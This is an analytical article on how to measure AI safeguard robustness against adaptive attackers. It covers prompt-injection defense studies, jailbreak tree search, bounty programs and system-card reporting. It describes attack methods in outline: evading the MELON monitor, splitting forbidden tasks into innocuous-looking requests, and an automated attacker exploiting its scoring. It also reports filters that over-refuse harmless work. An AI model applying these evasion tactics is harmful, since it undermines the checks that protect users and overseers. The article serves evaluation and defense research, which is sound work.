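Static attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defense. A developer who tested a new defense on this model with these attacks would therefore report a perfect score, even if the defense did nothing.

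Some defenses do better in the table than in the paper's summary. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses protect a model no better than having no defense, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search method's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, that drop is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. However, the search method's results vary a lot between runs, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on this result.

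PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also cut the share of users' tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much harmless work will stop some attacks by accident.

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text. An injection can't add new actions, so most of the attacks in the chosen scenarios would have been certain to fail against these systems. The twelve failures are therefore no evidence against this kind of defense. However, it suits only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

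Nasr and colleagues published the study at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

### People found what the search missed

The human contest and the search method overlapped in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

This comparison favors the people, because it sets one run of the search against up to 500 contestants. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two participants. Several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, a developer who relied on the single run would have recorded about nine of the 29 scenarios as safe, although people could break them all.

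The contest also shows that attempt-level rates can mislead when people choose their own attempts. In the MELON scenario, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. In the PromptGuard scenario, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without the filter and 23.8% with it. The filter probably did not help attackers. Participants differed in skill, and some may have resubmitted the same failing attack many times, so the rates partly reflect who took part and how persistent they were.

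Automated attackers have the opposite fault, which is that they exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker had to make the model output a target phrase, and it learned that repeating a string many times raised its score. This works because of a general tendency of language models, so it doesn't show how well the defense works. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand. In the contest, participants who thought the automatic scoring was wrong could appeal to human judges.

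### Is the attacker unrealistically strong?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with knowledge of the defense's design and plenty of computing power. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may have neither. That person also can't see the agent's reasoning, as the contestants could, or a filter's confidence score, which the search method received.

The researchers answer that they wanted to find out whether each defense works before asking how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can provide. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

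Their results are a stronger argument than this principle, because the attacks needed less than the assumptions allow. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. The contestants didn't know which defenses they might face. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions. The search used no information about this design and still reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. An attacker with full knowledge of the paper and code reached 95% by making the injection behave differently in the second run. Most of the attack's success therefore didn't depend on knowing the design, which added about 19 percentage points.

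The more generous assumption is that attackers get feedback. They can get some by rehearsing on a copy of the system, which is easy for an open model and a published filter but harder for a proprietary product with its own monitoring. The 90% figures are best read as the success rate of a capable attacker who has rehearsed. They don't predict what share of the injections now on the web would work.

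The study also can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of repeated attempts. The static attack was a fixed template, while the search could make 800 attempts, and more attempts alone raise the success rate. Tests that hold the number of attempts constant give clearer evidence.

### The same coding test with a stronger attacker

Anthropic cites the Nasr study in its September 2026 system card as a reason not to rely on static benchmarks. The card's two coding tests differ only in which version of Gray Swan's attacker they use, so they show how much a stronger attacker can change the reported rates.

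The table shows attempt-level success rates for models with extended thinking, first without and then with Anthropic's prompt injection probes.

| Model | Older attacker | Reduction from probes | Stronger attacker | Reduction from probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 4.5-fold | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 4.4-fold |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, then 2.42% | 4.0-fold | 86.87%, then 34.09% | 2.5-fold |
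| Opus 5 | 2.68%, then 0.39% | 6.9-fold | 90.93%, then 18.21% | 5.0-fold |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, then 0.09% | About 3-fold | 19.47%, then 15.76% | 1.2-fold |

Without probes, the success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, from about one attempt in 37 to nine in ten. The rate for Fable 5.1 rose 6-fold and the rate for Sonnet 5 about 65-fold. Because the increases were so uneven, the ranking changed too. Opus 5 looked much more robust than either Fable model against the older attacker, and less robust than both against the stronger one. (All the successes against Fable 5.1 were on requests that its classifier had rerouted to an older model.)

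For Fable 5.1, the probes reduced successful attacks by the same factor, about 4.5, under both attackers. A developer who reported only that reduction would have been accurate both times but would have left out the rise in residual risk from 2.05% to 12.80%, or from about 160 to about 1,020 successes in 8,000 attempts.

For Sonnet 5, the proportional reduction itself shrank from 3-fold to 1.2-fold. The 3-fold figure is imprecise because it rests on about 24 successful attacks without probes and seven with them, but the 1.2-fold figure rests on more than 1,000 in each condition. One possible explanation, which the card doesn't test, is that Sonnet 5 already resists crude injections, so the attacks that beat it are subtle ones that the probes also tend to miss.

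The scenario-level results are worse. With probes on, the older attacker broke Opus 5 in 11 of the 40 scenarios, and the stronger attacker broke it in all 40. Against Fable 5.1, the older attacker succeeded in 18 scenarios and the stronger one in 36. An attacker with 200 attempts would therefore have gained little from switching the probes off.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's threat model "highly permissive" and doesn't expect real attackers to match it, because Gray Swan optimized the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic still considers it a useful stress test and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

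This is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. But it doesn't explain the gap, because the older attacker also trained on the 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. If the threat model makes 90.93% too pessimistic, it should have made 2.68% too pessimistic as well, yet 2.68% was far too low even for that threat model. Detecting repeated attempts also does little against an attacker whose first attempt usually works.

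The test may still be too easy because the attacker hasn't adapted to the model under test. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the probes were on during the attacker's training. If they were off, 12.80% is the rate for an attacker that had no chance to learn how to get past them.

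### Learning from refusals

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated the effect of learning in a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each, one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as reviewing code or drafting support replies. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender replied in earlier ones, but the defender starts each round afresh.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five contests for every scenario and pairing, for a total of 945. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their ICML 2026 abstract.

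Part of this growth could come from repetition. To check, the researchers ran another 72 contests on three of the scenarios. In half, the attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in the other half it couldn't. The attacker had 15 attempts either way. The attacker with memory won 13 of 36 contests and the one without won none. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. Excluding two disputed wins, in which the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, leaves 11 wins against none.

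The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, but it shows why a developer can't calculate an adaptive attacker's success rate from independent attempts. In those scenarios, the attacker without a memory failed in all 540 attempts. By the rule of three, that result gives an upper bound of about 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, a series of 15 independent attempts would succeed at most 8% of the time, while the attacker who could learn succeeded 36% of the time.

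Attackers learn tactics specific to their target. Jain and colleagues recorded 62 winning sequences of inputs and replayed each one three times against all three models. The sequences worked on the original target in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. A test set made from old adaptive attacks is therefore biased in the same way as one made from competition attacks.

The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. As attackers, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of contests, Gemini in 12.1%, and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best one did alone, though they had three times the budget.

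The defender could not remember earlier rounds, which favored the attackers. In a separate experiment, letting it remember them cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. A product would lose this protection if attackers could open a new conversation for every attempt, because the defender would have no memory of the earlier ones.

### Fixed templates against tree search

Jailbreak tests show a similar gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful goals to attack the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. One family of attacks put each goal into six fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play. Another, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, used a language model to write several versions of a request, drop the weak ones and develop the rest over three steps. A reply counted as harmful only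 if at least four of five grader models agreed.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, successes per attempt | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) |
| Tree search, successes per goal | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) |

By the published rates, tree search looks about 50 times as effective as the templates against Opus 4.8 and 140 times as effective against Fable 5. But the rates have different denominators, since each template attempt is a single prompt and one tree search can send the model many. Comparing by goal is fairer. The templates broke at most 1.0% of goals on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, even if every success was on a different goal. Tree search therefore broke at least 8 times as many goals on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many on Fable 5.

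Not all of it comes from adapting to the model's replies. The first of the three steps produced about half of the apparent successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477, before panel review), and in the usual version of this method, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any reply. Those successes show the advantage of a request tailored to the goal by a language model over a template that anyone can copy.

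An attack that makes a single persuasive request, without feedback, succeeded on 0.42% of goals against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the newer model is less robust to persuasion, but he also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so both the attacker and the target changed. He argues that a stronger attacker should raise success rates by a similar amount for every kind of attack, and the increases weren't similar. Gray Swan's results cast doubt on that assumption, because its stronger attacker raised success rates 6-fold to 65-fold, depending on the model. Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, and that he hasn't done so.

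### How to tell whether the attack was any good

A high attack success rate shows that a defense can be broken, if the grading is right, but a low one could mean either that the defense is strong or that the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues write that testing can't prove a defense is robust; testers can only try hard to break it and fail. Several checks help readers judge how hard the testers tried.

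- **The attack works without the defense.** An attack with a 0% success rate against the unprotected system, like the static template on GPT-5 Mini, can't measure what a defense adds.
- **The attacker targeted the whole system.** The attacker should know about every safeguard and have practiced with all of them switched on.
- **A larger budget helps.** If ten times as many attempts bring no more successes, the attacker may be stuck. Even a plateau isn't proof of safety. The Nasr team's search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke the scenarios in which it had failed.
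- **More than one attacker tried, more than once.** Automated searches vary between runs and people notice different things, so the report should say how many independent runs and what kinds of attacker the testers used.
- **More help for the attacker doesn't lower the success rate.** When Jain and colleagues gave the attacker instructions tailored to defenders with a memory, its success rate fell from 31% to 15%. This could be chance, but it could also mean that the instructions were poor. The 15% shouldn't be quoted as the defender's robustness to a tailored attack.
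- **The attacker was willing to attack.** Many language models refuse to write jailbreaks, and a refusal by the attacker looks like a success for the defense. Franco avoided this by using models without safety training.
- **People read the transcripts.** They can catch attacks that exploit the scoring, and failures caused by software errors.

Gray Swan's older attacker would have done well on many of these checks. It had practiced on the 40 scenarios, had 200 attempts at each, and broke an unprotected Opus 5 in 27 of them. Only a stronger attacker's results showed how much it had missed.

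## How can resistance to an adaptive attacker be put into a number?

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't a sample from any fixed population, because each one depends on what the earlier ones revealed. This makes the share that succeed hard to interpret. Suppose an attacker fails 500 times and then finds a jailbreak that always works. The attempt-level success rate is 0.2% if they stop after one success and 50% if they use the jailbreak 500 times, even though the system is equally weak in both cases.

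The effort an attacker spends finding the first successful attack stays the same no matter how often the attacker repeats that attack. Testers can report that effort, or what it produced, in several ways.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Success against budget: the share of goals reached within a given number of hours, dollars or queries | Several independent attackers, followed at several budgets | What happens beyond the largest budget |
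| Time or cost to the first break | A definition of a break and a log of all effort, including dead ends | How much attackers differ, and how cheap the break is to reuse |
| Expert hours without a break | A record of who worked and for how long | Skill, duplicated work, and how close anyone came |
| Bounty price: the reward for which someone will hand over a break | A well-known offer with terms that attackers trust | Attackers who would rather keep the break or sell it elsewhere |
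| Number of distinct weaknesses found | A rule for telling two weaknesses apart | The effort per find, and the weaknesses nobody found |

If two teams search for weaknesses separately, the overlap in their findings can give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds ten and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's ten. If it also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones between them, so six are still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is too low when some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap.

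### Counting the attackers who never succeed

Most attackers in a test of a strong defense give up or run out of time before they break it, so their time to break is unknown. Leaving them out makes the system look much weaker than it is. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they solve it with survival analysis. In this method, an attacker who tries for 40 hours without success is a censored observation, which means the time to break is known only to be longer than 40 hours.

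The survival curve S(*t*) is the probability that the system has not been broken by time *t*. The hazard is the probability of a break in the next interval if there has been none so far:

h(*t*) = [S(*t* − 1) − S(*t*)] ÷ S(*t* − 1).

Testers usually estimate the curve with the Kaplan-Meier method. At each time a break occurs, they multiply the curve by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of attackers who succeeded at that time and *n* is the number still trying just before it. Suppose two of five red-teamers succeed, after 10 and 30 hours, and the others give up after 20, 40 and 40 hours. The curve falls to 4/5 at 10 hours. At 30 hours only three people are still trying, so it falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Averaging the two successful times would give 20 hours, but that leaves out the three people who never broke the system.

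The method assumes that attackers who stopped would have been as likely to succeed as those who continued. In a bounty program, people often quit because they are making no progress, which makes the curve too pessimistic about the defense. If the best attackers leave for a better-paid contest, the curve is too optimistic.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, which Topol (2026) calls preliminary, survival analysis is applied to jailbreaks. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small open models, repeating each prompt word for word until a grader recorded a jailbreak or ten tries had failed. After ten tries, 93% of prompts had not worked on Qwen 3, 90% on Llama 3.2 and 48% on Phi-3 Mini. The log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, found a significant difference between Phi-3 and the other two models (p < 0.0001) but not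 between Qwen and Llama (p = 0.48).

The study also reports a median time to jailbreak of two tries for both Llama and Phi-3, but these medians seem to cover only the prompts that worked. Half of all prompts had worked on Phi-3 between the sixth and tenth tries, while fewer than half ever worked on Llama. Phi-3's hazard fell over time, and Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the model's guardrails weaken. But these were single-turn attacks, so earlier tries shouldn't affect later ones. More likely, the easy prompts worked early and only harder ones remained. In a separate check, the grader disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases, and a single false success ends a prompt's run.

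Since every prompt got the same ten tries, the final survival figure is one minus the ASR at 10. The method would add more in a bounty program, where people stop at different times. The attacker in this study never changed the prompt, so the results don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

### No universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours

If the hazard is a constant λ per hour, the probability of no break in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

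λ ≈ 3/T,

which is the rule of three with hours in place of attempts.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of the formula. These filters on a model's input and output are trained on examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a two-month bounty program, Anthropic asked red-teamers for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 actively took part. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

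Anthropic estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based partly on participants' reports of their own time. The upper bound on the rate is therefore one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, ranging from one per 1,100 to one per 2,500 across that interval.

The count of zero is also debatable. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had raised a flag. Excluding it is fair in a study of the classifiers, but it should count in a claim about the whole system, because the break is just as useful to an attacker whichever part failed. One break in 4,720 hours gives an upper bound on the rate of one per 1,000 hours. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so none of these figures applies to a commercially viable product.

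### Is the rate constant?

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal.

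Suppose the hours were spread evenly over the week. After five days, a tester would have seen about 2,640 hours without a full pass and calculated an upper bound of one full pass per 880 hours. The actual rate over the next two days was one per 260 hours. Even if the true rate had been at the bound, the chance of four or more full passes in those two days would have been 3%.

Participants had learned by then which approaches worked, and working through eight levels takes time. The prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day may also have mattered. Whatever the cause, a bound from the quiet early hours gave little information about the hours that followed. The attackers' work was also easier than it would be in real use, because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week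 instead of patching them.

Total hours also don't show how the work was divided. The 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active participant. If a break takes one skilled person 100 hours of continuous work, 183 people could spend 26 hours each and find nothing. This is plausible, since the only universal jailbreak the bounty program produced against one of the successor systems took 100 hours. A report should therefore give the longest individual efforts as well as the total.

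The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak stops being a useful measure of resistance once someone shares the jailbreak. Another person can then copy it in a few minutes, even if it took 100 hours to find.

### Four systems and 21 breaks

Anthropic described the successors in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The paper counted a break as high-risk if the attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because the amount of red-teaming differed between systems, it compared them by breaks per query.

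| System | Queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version, with a probe of the model's activations as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

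The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, which addresses the main objection to the prototype. Anthropic says it is the most robust of the four systems. But its estimated break rate is based on a single break, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 28 breaks per million queries. An exact test comparing it with the oldest system gives a p-value of about 0.3. The production version may well be better, but two equally strong systems could also produce these counts.

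Attackers found no universal jailbreak of the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, so its bound is one per 580 hours. This is weaker than the prototype's bound because people spent less time attacking the production version. Anthropic also points out that the shortest time to a high-risk break was 30 hours for this system, longer than for the others. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even when the systems are equally strong.

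In the bounty program in the third row, no participant found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. According to Anthropic, experts outside the program did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools, so one constant success rate per query can't describe both groups.

Bounty prices are also hard to interpret. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for the prototype and paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour of estimated effort. Most participants earned little or nothing, so the price of a break can be far below the cost of the work spent looking for it. In the public challenge, which offered a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, participants found one within days. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, because the people able to win it may not have been interested. For the later systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight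 questions, which further complicates the comparison between rows.

Totals are even harder to interpret when the target isn't defined. SC Media reported that GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025, and that at least three groups soon claimed to have jailbroken it. Readers can't tell from the hours alone whether the testers had looked for the same kinds of jailbreak.

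### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the earlier system took 10 minutes to break and the later one took over seven hours. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

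Each system's time is a single observation, so under the constant-rate model, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. The tasks also differed, since the experts applied a publicly known attack to the earlier system and had to invent one for the later system. Much of the difference in time may therefore reflect whether a working attack was already publicly available, which is still useful for a developer to know. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

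Attack times can also differ widely within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, whose team does this work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In May 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported another universal jailbreak, which took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so the six-hour figure describes the earlier configuration. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

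Human work and computing can both be measured in dollars, so an attack's total cost can be given as one number. FAR.AI, a research organization, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. No attack produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. This is a censored observation, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. It also covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran, and a cleverer one might cost less than $14,000.

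### The strongest of many attacks

The average success rate across attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random. Real attackers can try several and keep what works, so the strongest attack matters most. Including ten useless attacks in the average would lower the reported success rate without making the system any safer.

However, if a tester uses the same data to pick the strongest attack and to measure its success rate, the measured rate will tend to be too high. Suppose that 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester tries each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 19% on average, just by luck. To avoid this, the tester can choose the attack on one set of requests and measure it on another. For a single system, the inflated rate is a cautious estimate, but it misleads in comparisons, because a system tested against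 20 attacks will tend to look weaker than an equally strong one tested against five.

Grading errors have a similar effect, because one misgraded reply can determine a worst-case score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a score for jailbreaks and expects it to vary more when attackers have larger budgets, since both the model and the grader must then be robust in every scenario.

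Maple and colleagues propose publishing the whole distribution of success rates over an attack's configurations. Besides the rate for each configuration, a paper would report the best rate, the mean, and two summary figures:

- the variant sensitivity measure, (best − mean) ÷ best, which is near 0 if all configurations work equally well and near 1 if only one does
- union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration broke.

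One test used nine configurations of the PAIR attack, each pairing one of three persuasion styles with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration broke 69% of requests and the average one 39.7%, for a sensitivity of 0.425. With three rounds each, the three styles together broke 88%. A developer who patched only what the best style had exposed would have missed 19% of the requests.

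Publishing every configuration's rate is a good proposal, and it takes little extra work because the testers already have the data. But the summary figures depend on which configurations are included. An attack with one round should be expected to work less well than an attack with three. When every configuration uses three rounds, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity is only 0.14, so most of the 0.425 came from including configurations with fewer rounds. Union coverage has the same weakness, since trying three styles takes three times as many attempts as trying one. Running the best style three times would be a fairer comparison.

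### How a figure ages

A system's risk can rise even when its developer changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured this with more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, and gave each attack up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

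The average success of an attacker rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models:

gap = ln[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] − ln[*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)],

where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's scores. The logarithm of the odds of success rises linearly with the gap, so the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. For example, take an invented target with a score of 70%, and suppose that the log odds of success equal the gap. An attacker that scores 50% succeeds 30% of the time. When a new model with a score of 85% takes over the attack, the rate becomes 71%, although nobody has touched the target.

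The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, and much stronger models are now available. A success rate measured in 2025 may therefore be badly out of date for a system still in service. Figures given in hours can also become outdated, because an expert with a capable AI assistant gets more done in an hour than one without.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as targets improve, but this is less certain because they treat human ability as fixed. Davies reports that his team has answered each advance in defense with more sophisticated attacks. The Panfilov analysis also excludes three early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. AISI found almost no relation between capability and robustness in data from a public competition (R² = 0.097), and attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers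 put into them. The two results are compatible if capability helps a model resist weaker attackers but offers little protection against skilled people.

Developers can check how outdated a figure is by running a current attacker against the old system, with the same requests, budget and grader as before. If they also ran the old attacker against the new system, they could see how much of any improvement came from the defense.

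## What do developers' system cards report now?

For its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reran an updated attack test on older systems. The attacker is a language model without safety training that plays a human red-teamer seeking help with hacking, for example to encrypt a victim's files. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, sees when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Since the previous report, Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader that looks for faked successes, so it tested four models again, with eight runs each. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

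Most published results are harder to compare, both between developers and between one card and the next.

### Eight questions about four results

The table covers three results from the Fable 5.1 card and one that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. "Not stated" means the developer doesn't give the information alongside the result.

| | Harmful requests, Fable 5.1 | Automated hacking attacker, Fable 5.1 | Outside red team, Fable 5.1 | Cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra |
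|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts and number of scenarios | Not stated | Eight runs per model; number of tasks not stated | Over 6,500 requests; 11 possible breaks in four tasks; total number of tasks not stated | Not stated |
| Intervals | Yes, but none for perfect scores in the election test | Error bars | Not stated | Not stated |
| One attempt or many | One message | Up to 400 calls | Many, over about 74 hours | Not stated |
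| Static or adaptive | Static | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not stated |
| Who ran the test | The developer | The developer | Trajectory Labs; the developer reviewed the breaks | The developer |
| Safeguards on and off | Off, with and without a system prompt | On | On | Unclear: "new training techniques for model robustness" |
| Benign refusals | Separate test | Separate tests | Separate tests | Fewer than before; rate not stated |
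| Grader accuracy | Not stated; grading is "deliberately conservative" | Not stated; a program checks the outcome | Not stated; the developer read transcripts | Not stated |

The wording in the safeguards row suggests, but does not confirm, that OpenAI tested Astra without its classifiers. If so, attacks might succeed against the whole product far less often than Astra's 91.5% refusal rate implies.

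When the number of test cases is missing, the reported percentage sometimes lets readers work out a minimum. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against injections in outside material. If these are simple shares of test cases, the first test had at least 6,667 cases, because a single failure in a smaller test would lower the score to 99.98% or less. The second test could have had as few as 174 cases, with five failures. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate would then be 0.9% to 6.6%, but with 17,400 cases it would be much narrower.

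The margins of error in Anthropic's test of harmful requests are also unclear. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%) and Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time (± 0.16%). If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, Anthropic collected about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Or it may have calculated the two margins differently, and readers need the response counts to tell which explanation is right.

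The outside red team's result shows that a short description can make a count of zero much more informative. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, found no universal jailbreak and no working exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. Of the contractor's 11 possible breaks, one turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

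The number of successes is therefore zero if the attacker may use only Fable 5.1, and four if the attacker may combine models, as real attackers can. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well without Fable 5.1, in which case it would have added little. Anthropic does not present a test result for this, but it describes the sessions in enough detail for readers to disagree. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 74 hours is weaker evidence than it may seem, because, assuming a constant rate, it gives an upper bound of one per 25 hours.

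The same card gives counts but no bounds for other testers' results. Gray Swan's attacker got useful information on none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use ones, and produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios. If the cases were independent and representative, the one-sided 95% upper bounds on the attacker's success rate would be 3% for the harmful queries and 12% for the exploit scenarios.

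### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes such cards as a source of "essential information". Anyone who compares that card with Anthropic's 200-page system card will underestimate how much Google publishes.

In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". If a later version in the family gets only a card, readers have to assume that its safeguards work as well as those described in the full report. In the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes how it uses public literature, case studies and expert surveys to identify threats. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

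*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model with documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It judges each document by whether an outsider can trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the measures that reduce the risk, and then to the risk that remains. This is a good test for robustness figures too, because a developer can publish dozens of attack success rates without explaining which ones affected the decision to release.

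xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and covers both the model's behavior and its safeguards. xAI last updated it in August 2025, before the current generation of models, so it can't support a comparison with the 2026 cards.

The available comparison for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, covers dangerous capabilities rather than resistance to attacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no published biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek R1, compared with more than ten for Claude 4 Opus. Without such evaluations, readers can't judge how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, even if they know how often jailbreaks succeed.

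### What has improved since 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, although the company had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On April 2, 2025, a Google spokesperson said a card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. According to Fortune, AI safety experts criticized both the card Google eventually published and Meta's similarly short card for Llama 4.

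The 2026 cards contain many figures that readers need for the calculations in earlier sections. Anthropic's June card gives attempt-level and scenario-level results for the same coding test, the July card gives success rates at one and 15 attempts, and the September card shows which model answered when a classifier rerouted a request. Each of these additions exposed a weakness that a single rate would have hidden.

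Anthropic has also become more open about how much its safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table for the first time. The models have identical parameters, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A footnote attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In July, by contrast, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable, and it took an outside benchmarking company to discover that a classifier was sending its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

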